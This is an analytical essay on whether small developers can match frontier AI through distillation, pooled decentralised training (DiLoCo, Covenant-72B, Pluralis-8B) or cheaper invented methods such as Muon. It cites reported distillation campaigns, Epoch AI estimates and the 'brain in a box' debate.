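Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimates that distillation might cut a company's training compute several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Ho calls the evidence patchy. Models distilled from R1 used several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA scores, and more than a hundred times less than ordinary models with the same MATH scores. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the test, it is weak evidence about general ability.

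Ho therefore looks for models that kept their ability across many tests. Olmo 3 did better than the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so Ho treats the sixfold saving in tokens as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. They score only slightly worse on many tests, and voters preferred GPT-5 to its mini version only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do noticeably worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts.

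Lambert puts less weight on distillation. Interconnects' February 2026 article described it as very useful for catching up quickly in an unfamiliar area, but not as a crucial factor in how well Chinese models perform after post-training. By that summer Lambert thought its relative contribution was falling. A company distils around a million examples to start its model off in a new area, such as research physics, but still has to generate and filter more data and run large-scale reinforcement learning. The more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning, the less a rival can gain by copying text.

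The US government takes nearly the opposite view. In September 2026, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The advisory says distillation shortened their timelines and cut their costs significantly, but does not measure by how much. Some of its details are hard to believe. Its list of models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1. It also says Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 because the two came out too close together.

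Ho and Lambert both think that a company also needs to do its own reinforcement learning, with its own compute, to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of task. Their estimates are more persuasive than the advisory's because both explain their reasoning and Lambert has built models this way.

Even a fivefold saving, the optimistic end of Ho's range, would do little to help a small developer match the frontier. Ho asked whether distillation could close the gap for companies with a tenth of a frontier company's compute, but the volunteer group's $1 million is about a thousandth of the rental cost of Grok 4's training. A fivefold saving would narrow that gap from about 1,000-fold to 200-fold. In the lag formula, with costs falling 2.5-fold a year, that would shorten the 7.5-year wait by about 1.8 years (ln 5 ÷ ln 2.5). The resulting model would also no longer count as built from scratch.

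### Distillation at company scale

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms of service. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

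Interconnects estimates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At GLM-5.2's price, which is far below Claude's, 150 billion output tokens would cost $660,000. A volunteer group could hardly afford that and would then have little left for training. DeepSeek's exchanges, however, numbered only a fifth as many as the examples used to train R1's distilled models, and Interconnects expected them to have a negligible effect on the company's next model.

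Later campaigns were much larger. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) gives these counts:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

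Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry rejected the US government's accusations of industrial-scale distillation as having no basis in fact or law. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and has long supported limits on chip exports to China, so it has reasons to stress the threat. But it is the only party that can see the traffic to its own models, and its figures are specific.

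The number of exchanges shows how much effort the companies made but is weak evidence of how much their models improved. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected, though it gives no figures. That fits s1, which improved a great deal on one kind of problem with 1,000 examples, a number one person with an ordinary account could collect. The companies needed millions because they wanted their models to improve at many things at once, including programming, data analysis and using other software.

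### What the student needs from others

Wani and colleagues calculate that their distilled 8-billion-parameter model took over 2,000 times less compute than training the original Qwen3 8B. The comparison leaves out that their model started as Qwen3 8B. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B on 36 trillion tokens, which by the same formulas took 1.26 million H100-hours, or about $3.8 million at $3 an hour. A small developer pays only for the final 622 hours and gets the original training free. Paying for both would cost nearly four times the volunteer group's budget.

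The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation can't be used directly to advance the state of the art, because it requires an existing teacher model. There are partial exceptions. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from Opus inside the company. Anthropic had full access to the teacher and could afford to try many versions. None of Hendriks's student models beat the 27-billion-parameter model that generated most of their training examples, even on the narrow task they were trained for.

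The student's size also limits what it can learn. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. The largest model that fits on one gaming card has about a seventieth of Kimi K3's parameters. K3 uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, so a student that size might come fairly close to its step-by-step reasoning, but it could store much less of K3's knowledge.

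## Can volunteers pool their computers to train a large model?

Fine-tuning and distillation both start from a model that a company has paid to pretrain. Small developers who want to do the pretraining themselves could pool their computers, as the volunteers behind the Go program Leela Zero did. Their work was easy to share because each computer could play practice games without contacting the others, but pretraining a language model is much harder to split up.

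### Why training chips sit side by side

In ordinary training, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different text. After each batch, the groups calculate how every parameter should change, average the results and apply the same update. In a large run the chips do this several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

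Suppose the model has 10 billion parameters and each proposed change is a 32-bit number. One full set of changes is 10¹⁰ × 32 = 3.2 × 10¹¹ bits, or 40 GB. At every step, a participant has to send about that much and receive as much back, a total of 6.4 × 10¹¹ bits.

- The fastest data-centre links carry 3.2 terabits a second, according to Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*. The exchange takes 0.2 seconds.
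- A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Counting both directions at that speed, the exchange takes three hours.

Training on a trillion tokens might require 120,000 such steps, so the exchanges alone would take 40 years. Epoch AI did the same calculation for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and got 5,000 years.

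### Many local steps, one rare exchange

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind found a way to exchange updates much less often. Their method, described by Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, works in rounds:

1. Every participant starts with the same model, θ, and takes a different part of the training text.
2. Each one trains its copy alone for H steps, where H can be as high as 500.
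3. Participant i, whose copy has become θᵢ, calculates its total change, θ − θᵢ.
4. The k participants exchange these changes and average them: Δ = (1/k) Σᵢ (θ − θᵢ).
5. Everyone applies the same outer update, which in its simplest form is θ − αΔ, and begins the next round from the result.

If α is 1, the new model is the average of the participants' copies. The original method also adds momentum, which carries part of the updates from earlier rounds into the current one.

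With H = 500, the 10-billion-parameter example needs 240 exchanges instead of 120,000. These would take a month in total over the home connection, or about a week if each change were sent as an 8-bit number.

Later methods compress the exchange much further. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo. For every block of 4,096 parameters, a participant sends only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for the size of each and 12 bits for its position. This takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The participant saves the changes it left out and adds them to the next round, so small changes are delayed, not lost.

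The drawback of these savings is that the copies drift apart while they train alone. Douillard and colleagues found that DiLoCo with eight participants did as well as ordinary training. But Epoch AI calculates from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute 1.5-fold. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model. No one has tested the method with that many participants.

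DiLoCo also requires every participant to hold the whole model. For the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B, that meant a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The alternative is pipeline parallelism, which gives each machine a few of the model's layers. Each machine does its part of the calculation and passes the intermediate results to the next, so a gaming card can help train a model far too big for its memory. But the machines must communicate throughout the calculation, so they have to compress those results heavily. Communication is less of a bottleneck for larger models because, as Epoch AI points out, doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between machines but quadruples the calculation.

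### The runs so far

The table's compute figures are estimates from the formula used earlier for distillation, 6 × parameters × tokens, except for Pluralis-8B and INTELLECT-1, whose totals come from the developers or Epoch AI. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | MMLU |
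|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 30, up to 14 servers at once | 32.7% |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved list | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70, up to 20 servers at once | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | 330 machines, about 60 at once, plus the company's own | Not reported |
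| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 rented GPUs | Not reported |
| Llama 2 70B, for comparison (2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | One company, Meta | 65.6% |

Consilience, from the startup Nous Research, did no better than guessing on MMLU, and INTELLECT-1, from the startup Prime Intellect, did only a little better. Covenant-72B was the first pooled model to match a well-known commercial one, scoring about as well as Llama 2 70B with a little over half the compute. However, *ImportAI 449* (2026) notes that Meta released Llama 2 in 2023. Lidin and colleagues ran all the MMLU tests in the table themselves under the same conditions.

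Covenant-72B used the most compute of these runs, about as much as $1 million buys in rented H100 time and about a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Orion-100B has more parameters, but its organisers stopped it after two days because of the cost, when it had seen a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. A demonstration in May 2026 went further only in model size, training a 176-billion-parameter model across four machines, according to Victor in *Bittensor This Week*. Such tests show that the software can handle a model of that size, but they are far from producing a useful one.

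A contest in the summer of 2026 combined entrants' work without linking their computers. Each entrant downloaded the current best model, trained it alone by any method, and submitted the result. The new version replaced the old one only if it predicted text better by a statistically reliable margin. According to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the winning model's page on Hugging Face, 203 of 2,163 challengers replaced the best model in 70 days. The final winner has 8.6 billion parameters and scored 75.3% on MMLU, eight points above Covenant-72B.

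That is the best score of any of these projects, and the method avoids almost all of the bandwidth problem because entrants only download and upload whole models. But only one entrant's work survives each round, so the others' compute is wasted. Entrants could also train on any text, including text written by stronger models, and the organisers have not documented the data or any check for leaked test questions. The result therefore can't show how well a group could do from scratch.

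Pooling works better for post-training because scattered machines can work separately to generate the attempts that reinforcement learning needs, each using a slightly out-of-date copy of the model. For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve a 32-billion-parameter model this way. The generating machines did four times as much computation as the ones that updated the model. Nous Research post-trained Hermes 4.3 on 24 machines in its Psyche network, and the company's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the model did better than a version trained in one place.

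Both projects used a large company's weights. INTELLECT-2 began as Alibaba's QwQ-32B. According to Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company ended the Consilience run, which it regarded as proof that the method worked, and turned to smaller experiments and to post-training a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. Prime Intellect later trained INTELLECT-3 in a conventional centralised setting.

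### Who takes part

Few of the participants are volunteers with home computers. INTELLECT-1 ran on servers with eight H100s each, lent by 30 sponsors that included companies and some individuals. According to Intel Capital, one of its investors, Prime Intellect itself has raised $130 million in a single funding round that also included Nvidia's investment arm.

Anyone could join the Covenant-72B training run, but a server that met its requirements rents for about $50 an hour. Participants earned tokens from Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that pays people for computing work, and were more like small data-centre operators than hobbyists. Cruz, who works on a rival Bittensor project, objects in *Orion-100B* that "almost no one can join" such a run.

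Pluralis-8B came closest to a true volunteer run. The startup Pluralis Research split the model into seven stages and opened five of them to the public (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). It barred most data-centre chips, and 55% of the contributed machines used gaming cards. But the typical machine had 504 GB of ordinary memory and a download speed of 703 megabits a second, so many were probably servers, not home PCs.

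Pluralis also ran 44 machines of its own. If these were all alike, they supplied more than half the run's computing capacity. Only the company's machines ran the first and last stages and the step that averaged everyone's changes.

Pluralis had plenty of willing contributors. Over 40 days, 612 separate addresses asked to join and it admitted 208. It capped outside machines at 60 because adding more copies of each stage makes the copies drift further apart. In an earlier run, Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model.

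### Unreliable and dishonest participants

Unlike a data centre, where one owner controls every machine, an open network has to cope with machines that drop out or fall behind and with contributors who cheat. During the training of Pluralis-8B, contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once, around two-thirds of the way through the run, the model's error rose briefly and then recovered without intervention.

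Cheating is a more serious problem when the network pays for work. A participant might copy someone else's update or submit a meaningless one and still collect tokens. Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet to prevent this. A validator applies a participant's update to the model and measures whether the model gets better at predicting a small sample of text. Each participant has its own share of the training text, so an update that improves predictions more on other text than on that share is probably copied and gets a negative score. The system also scales down unusually large updates so that no participant can dominate the average.

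On average, Gauntlet used the work of 16.9 of the 24.4 active participants in each round. Some of the rest may have been honest, since the system kept spare participants to replace any who dropped out. Templar Research's *Checkpoint One* also reports that validators sometimes ran out of memory and that miners fell out of sync with the run. Checking average prediction error might also miss an update that improves the model overall while adding a hidden fault.

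Pluralis instead checks machines before they join. A central service tests each machine's speed, verifies that it is running unmodified software and gives it a temporary digital pass. Both approaches leave somebody in charge of who takes part. When Cruz's team opened an earlier system to the public in June 2025, it collapsed almost immediately under overload and deliberate attacks, and the team spent most of a year on small tests. The team ran Orion-100B entirely on GPUs it had rented in five American data centres.

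Money also makes it harder to keep a group together. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), the Covenant team quit the network and sold its tokens soon after finishing the model. Its successors promised a trillion-parameter run, but their next model has about 110 billion parameters, and the version described in greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* was still untrained, with random values for its parameters.

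### The price of a useful FLOP

Organisers usually report utilisation, the share of time that the chips spend training instead of waiting. Jaghouar and colleagues give 83% for INTELLECT-1 across three continents and 96% within the United States. Lidin and colleagues give 94.5% for Covenant-72B, with 20 minutes of training followed by 70 seconds of communication. That seems optimistic, because a compressed update for a 72-billion-parameter model is still about 2 GB, which would take more than two minutes to upload at the 110 megabits a second they assume.

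Utilisation also leaves out slow chips and rejected work. Avraham and colleagues compared the text processed with the advertised speed of all the chips in the run, and found that Pluralis-8B was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s. The model's final error was slightly higher than that of a centralised comparison run. But the comparison model used the same compression between layers, so the difference in error does not include any loss of quality from compression.

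Training Covenant-72B cost an estimated $1.6 million, based on its settings and a price of $50 per server-hour. In each round a server processed 30 batches of 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 11.8 million tokens, so the run took about 93,000 server-rounds. At 21 minutes each, that is about 33,000 server-hours. Including the servers whose work Gauntlet did not use raises the cost to about $2.4 million. The same number of FLOP on rented H100s, at $3 an hour each and 40% of peak speed, would cost about $1 million.

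Cruz argues that splitting a model between cheap GPUs makes pooled training economically attractive, because 16 older A100s rent for $20 an hour in total. But they are also much slower than a $50-an-hour server. Two days on Orion-100B's 48 GPUs cost about $2,900 at Cruz's prices, and the same computation would cost about $1,400 on H100s.

People who already own an idle gaming card don't have to rent one, so their main cost is electricity. This is the best economic case for pooling, but the amounts of computation pooled have been small. The Pluralis-8B training run used as much computation in 40 days as 22 rented H100s would have provided for about $64,000. A volunteer group with $1 million could rent that much computation 15 times without recruiting anyone.

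### How far could pooled training grow?

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest pooled training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. When it published these figures in December 2025, frontier runs still used about 1,000 times as much compute. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in about five years; Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half.

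Growth has recently been slower than the 20-fold trend, which includes years when pooled runs were tiny and fast growth was easy. Compute grew eightfold in the roughly 15 months between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, or a little over fivefold a year. The frontier is growing at about the same rate, so the gap would never close at that pace. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B came later and used less compute than Covenant-72B.

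Bandwidth probably won't limit pooled training for some time. Epoch AI calculates that sending only a quarter of the changes, at 4 bits each, would let a run like INTELLECT-1 train a model eight times larger. That model would also need eight times as much text, so the run could use 64 times the compute. Overlapping communication with training might allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together, these methods would bring a pooled run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to GPT-4's total, although nobody has yet combined them all at scale.

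Epoch AI sees recruiting enough chips as the harder problem, and it uses two earlier networks to judge what is possible:

- Folding@home, a project in which volunteers simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would give 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the same as GPT-4. This is an optimistic comparison, because protein simulations divide into separate jobs and need very little communication.
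- Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times Grok 4's total. Bitcoin's owners bought that equipment to make a profit, so a network on this scale would be an industry and not a group of volunteers.

Today's networks are much slower than either. Epoch AI estimated the effective speed of the network training Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. At that speed the run would have taken six days, but it took months, so the practical gap was probably several thousandfold.

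Epoch AI concludes that pooled runs will not catch up with the frontier this decade, even though the technology could support much larger ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that large companies could use some of the same methods to connect their own distant sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, which is far beyond any volunteer network.

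Pooled training could still weaken rules that rely on finding large data centres. Epoch AI argues that such rules can only control models too big to train on scattered computers. If a network as large as Folding@home were used to train AI, that limit would be somewhere near the compute used to train GPT-4.

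## Can a small group invent a cheaper method?

Pooled training, fine-tuning and distillation all rely on methods that large companies already use, at a scale that small developers can't match. A small group could get around that limit by inventing a method that needs far less compute. The usual estimates of budgets and lags would no longer apply, because they are based on costs falling gradually.

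### The "brain in a box" argument

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, made the best-known recent case for this in 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1*. Its subtitle, "Brain in a box in a basement", refers to an old scenario in which a small team builds a superintelligence, a system much better than people at almost everything, on modest hardware. The argument runs roughly as follows:

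1. Large language models will never become superintelligent, however much companies scale them up. Byrnes states this as a belief and doesn't argue for it.
2. A better method must exist, because the brain uses one. Byrnes describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm running across 100 million similar units. The genome that specifies it is fairly small, yet the same design produced farming, science and computers.
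3. Different learning methods need different amounts of compute, so the requirements of language models say little about those of their successor.
4. The successor would need about one gaming GPU to match a person, both for running and for training from scratch.
5. Once such a system does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research.

If this is right, tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could train a superintelligence soon after someone discovers the method, and monitoring large data centres would help only slightly. Byrnes would prefer AGI to come later, and he worries that campaigns against language models overlook the researchers trying to replace those models.

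Byrnes's hardware estimate comes from his earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He starts with the number of signals that cross the brain's synapses (the connections between nerve cells), which he puts at 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ a second. He allows one floating-point operation for each, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a tenth of an H100's peak speed. He suspects the true requirement is perhaps a hundred times lower, since a program using the brain's method needn't imitate every cell, but he doesn't justify that factor. For memory, he estimates that a brain stores at most 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 GB, which fits on a gaming card. He gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of 2023 could run a human-level system.

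By the same numbers, training would take about 10²³ FLOP (thirty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second), which would cost around $200,000 on rented H100s at $3 an hour and 40% utilisation. The volunteer group could afford five such runs. In 2025, Byrnes estimated that researchers would use only something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks, which would cost about $10,000, the hobbyist's whole budget.

These calculations show that the brain's requirements are small compared with those of a frontier training run, but not that anyone can find the brain's method. The brain also evolved over a long time, and if a program has to repeat some of that search, it will need much more than one lifetime's compute.

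### Would someone already have found it?

One objection, which Byrnes associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that companies have spent billions of dollars on AI, so someone would have found a much better method by now if one existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely see a sudden breakthrough that could have happened years earlier, but he thinks it sometimes happens, as with wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points to Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect, which is simple in hindsight but came after decades of confusion. His main answer is again the cortex, which nobody yet understands.

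Another of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that had resisted proof despite a $1 million prize. It was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. Byrnes was right that a solvable problem can stay unsolved for a very long time. But AI's role in the proof fits a rival prediction, that AI systems will find the next method themselves, which would favour whoever runs the most of them. Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids, comparable to a search engine, and that is harder to believe now than in 2025.

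In the most detailed objection posted under the essay, a commenter known as Ryan argues that before anyone has the complete method, someone will have a worse version that wastes compute. A company with a large cluster could make that version useful by running it at enormous scale, perhaps combined with a language model. Ryan expects this to happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, and expects the resulting system to automate much of AI research. Ryan also estimates that Go programs needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from the level of a skilled player to well beyond the best humans.

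Byrnes replies that the intermediate versions won't be worth scaling up, because a brain-like system won't do anything language models can't until it is nearly finished. He also thinks that adding imitation of human text would hold such a system back. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that the long series of efficiency gains in language models comes largely from their dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like system wouldn't share.

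A lot therefore depends on whether partial versions of the method are useful. One reader argued that they must be, because evolution builds things in small steps that each have to help. Another answered that engineers copying a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece. Both points seem reasonable, but neither establishes how AI researchers would arrive at the method.

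A further objection is that machine learning may already have found much of what the cortex does, a view one reader attributed to the neuroscientist Beren Millidge. The reader added that several alternatives to the Transformer perform only about as well as it does, which suggests that they share a limit and that most further gains will come from scale.

### What past advances cost to develop

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Google developed the modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws (formulas that predict how a model improves with more compute) and reasoning models. Both companies had more compute than almost anyone else.

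But the first experiments were often cheap. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining methods that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. Barnett, who works at MIRI, went back to the paper that introduced each method and added up the compute its experiments used. This table shows some of them, with the rental cost at $3 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation:

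| Method | Year | Developed in | Compute (FLOP) | Cost in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, the standard optimiser | 2017 | University | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | $40 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Industry | 4 × 10¹⁹ | $80 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | University | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,300 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | Industry | 1.9 × 10²¹ | $4,000 |
| DeepMind's 2022 scaling laws | 2022 | Industry | 1.1 × 10²³ | $220,000 |
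| DeepSeek's memory-saving attention | 2024 | Industry | 1.6 × 10²³ | $330,000 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Industry | 3.9 × 10²³ | $800,000 |

The Transformer's inventors trained all the models in their paper on one machine with eight GPUs. Twenty-seven of the methods took a measurable amount of compute. A hobbyist's $10,000 would cover the published experiments for any one of 14 of them, and the volunteer group's $1 million would cover those for any one of the 27. The other nine methods took almost no computation, but testing them often required many chips at once because they divide work between machines. Testing one of them, from Nvidia, used hardware equal to about 480 H100s.

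Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to do much to slow the invention of better methods. A limit of eight H100s per researcher would still have permitted about half of the methods on the list. This is the strongest historical evidence for the garage-developer argument.

Yet companies developed 29 of the 36 methods, and universities only seven. The cost of the first experiments can't explain this, since universities could have afforded so many of them. The gap is probably due partly to companies employing more of the best researchers and engineers, and partly to how Barnett chose the list. Developers tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek had invented five of the 17 methods listed for V3.

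Barnett's figures cover only the published experiments, not the failed attempts, the earlier research that the inventors built on, or the later tests of whether a method still worked in bigger models. This other work can cost far more than the $80 for the Transformer. It matters because the most valuable methods tend to save more compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two such methods, the move to the Transformer and DeepMind's scaling laws. Most of the smaller improvements they tested saved less than half the compute each. These savings also overlapped, so the actual combined gain was 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold when the separate gains were multiplied.

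Byrnes's scenario therefore needs a kind of advance with no clear precedent. He expects the new method to beat a 2022 language model with a thousandth of the training compute, so its advantage would have to be huge in a small run. The largest advances so far have helped more in large runs than in small ones.

DeepSeek has shown that a shortage of chips can encourage invention. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares DeepSeek's V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million on faster chips. But DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at scale, and the company had thousands of times a hobbyist's budget to test them.

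Barnett finds that the compute used to develop each innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $2 million at 2026 prices, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Small groups might get by with less if they designed their experiments more carefully, but they would have less room for error.

### Muon and FlashAttention

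FlashAttention, which university researchers published in 2022, is an example of what a small team can invent. It speeds up attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each word to the others. It gives the same result as standard attention but arranges the calculation to suit the chip's memory. The experiments used hardware equivalent to about two and a half H100s. Meta later adopted the method for Llama 3.

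The other is Muon, the optimiser that Karpathy used to match GPT-2 cheaply. Keller Jordan and six collaborators published it in 2024, after developing it in the NanoGPT speedrun. A run at the contest's starting record of 45 minutes on eight H100s would cost $18 at 2026 prices, and runs became cheaper as the record time fell. The low cost let contestants discard bad ideas quickly. The blogger varunneal quotes Jordan as saying "I only trust speedruns" about claims for new optimisers.

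Most optimisers work out the change to each parameter separately. Muon treats a whole table of parameters as one object. If M is the table of proposed changes, it can be split into

M = U S Vᵀ

where U and V describe a set of independent directions and S gives the strength of the change in each one. Usually a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon replaces M with approximately U Vᵀ, so that all the directions have about the same strength and the model learns from the weak ones as well.

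Calculating U, S and V exactly would be slow, so Muon scales M down until no strength is above 1, then applies a simple formula five times:

p(x) = 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

Repeating it pushes each strength towards 1. A strength of 0.05 ends up close to 1, but a strength of 0.003 reaches only about 0.1, so the weakest directions still contribute little.

Jordan, in *Muon optimizer*, claims that a model trained with Muon learns over 30% more from each piece of text and takes less than 3% more time. Moonshot reported that Muon doubled compute efficiency compared with AdamW. Independent tests found smaller gains. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned 11 optimisers with equal care. Muon and its closest rivals were up to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW for models with about 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times for models with 1.2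 billion. The group also doubled the speed of a commonly used AdamW setup by changing only its learning rate, the size of each adjustment. Many claims of a doubling may therefore come from comparing against a badly tuned optimiser. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10–15% less training text.

If costs fell 2.5-fold a year, even a twofold gain would shorten a small developer's lag by only about nine months, and a 1.1-fold gain by about five weeks. Both gains are far smaller than the thousandfold saving that Byrnes describes.

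Large companies also had to do more work before they could rely on Muon. In *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026) trained seven models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters and measured the strengths in the proposed changes to the models' weights. In some of the last layers, typical strengths fell almost in inverse proportion to model size. The researchers predict that the usual five steps will not be enough for those layers at frontier scale. DeepSeek used ten steps for V4. A hobbyist would have no reason to notice this problem and could not test the fix.

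### Tiny puzzle-solving networks

Two networks from 2025 seem at first to be better evidence that a small, unfunded developer can make a breakthrough. Both were tested on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has 27 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as Kimi K3, and solved 40.3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau developed from it, has 5 to 7 million parameters and scored 44.6%, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). Many commercial language models scored lower at the time. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the annual ARC contest, the Tiny Recursive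 Model also scored 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and its paper won the contest's first prize for papers.

The Tiny Recursive Model saves parameters by using the same small network many times. It starts with the question, a first guess at the answer and a set of internal notes. It updates the notes several times, then uses them to improve the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. A large network would need many separate layers for those steps.

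These networks' skill is less general than their scores suggest. A language model reads a new puzzle's examples before answering, but these networks see the examples only during training. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) explains that its training data included the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, though not the answers to the test grids. Each puzzle has its own label, and the network learns during training what the label stands for. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this learned label is the only link between a puzzle's examples and its test question. The method also turns each puzzle into 1,000 variants by rotating or reflecting the grids and changing the colours.

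The network therefore can't solve a new puzzle until someone trains it on that puzzle's examples. This is a legitimate way to solve puzzles, but it makes the comparison with language models misleading, because those models also write software and answer questions about law. The network's advantage on the puzzles didn't last. In CAISI's 2026 tests, GPT-5.5 solved most of ARC-AGI-2, though its questions may have differed from those given to the Tiny Recursive Model.

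The recursive design seems to help. In tests reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, a model with this design scored more than twice as high as an ordinary Transformer trained directly on the puzzles. But nobody has shown that the advantage carries over to general ability. Jolicoeur-Martineau also had institutional help. *Less is More* (2025), the paper on the Tiny Recursive Model, acknowledges computing resources from the Canadian AI institute Mila and a national computing alliance.

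### AI agents as research labour

A small group is short of both people and chips, and AI agents could help with the shortage of people. One person can now direct a research programme that would once have needed a team. Karpathy did this in 2026 with autoresearch, whose agents sped up his GPT-2 recipe.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger trial in the spring of 2026. For two weeks, the company let two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, work on a version of the speedrun in which they could change the optimiser and a few related settings. The goal was to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The agents ran about 10,000 experiments. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

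The trial used 14,000 hours on H200s, a newer version of the H100. At $3 an hour that is $42,000, not counting the cost of the 23.9 billion tokens that the agents processed. A hobbyist couldn't afford this, but a volunteer group could.

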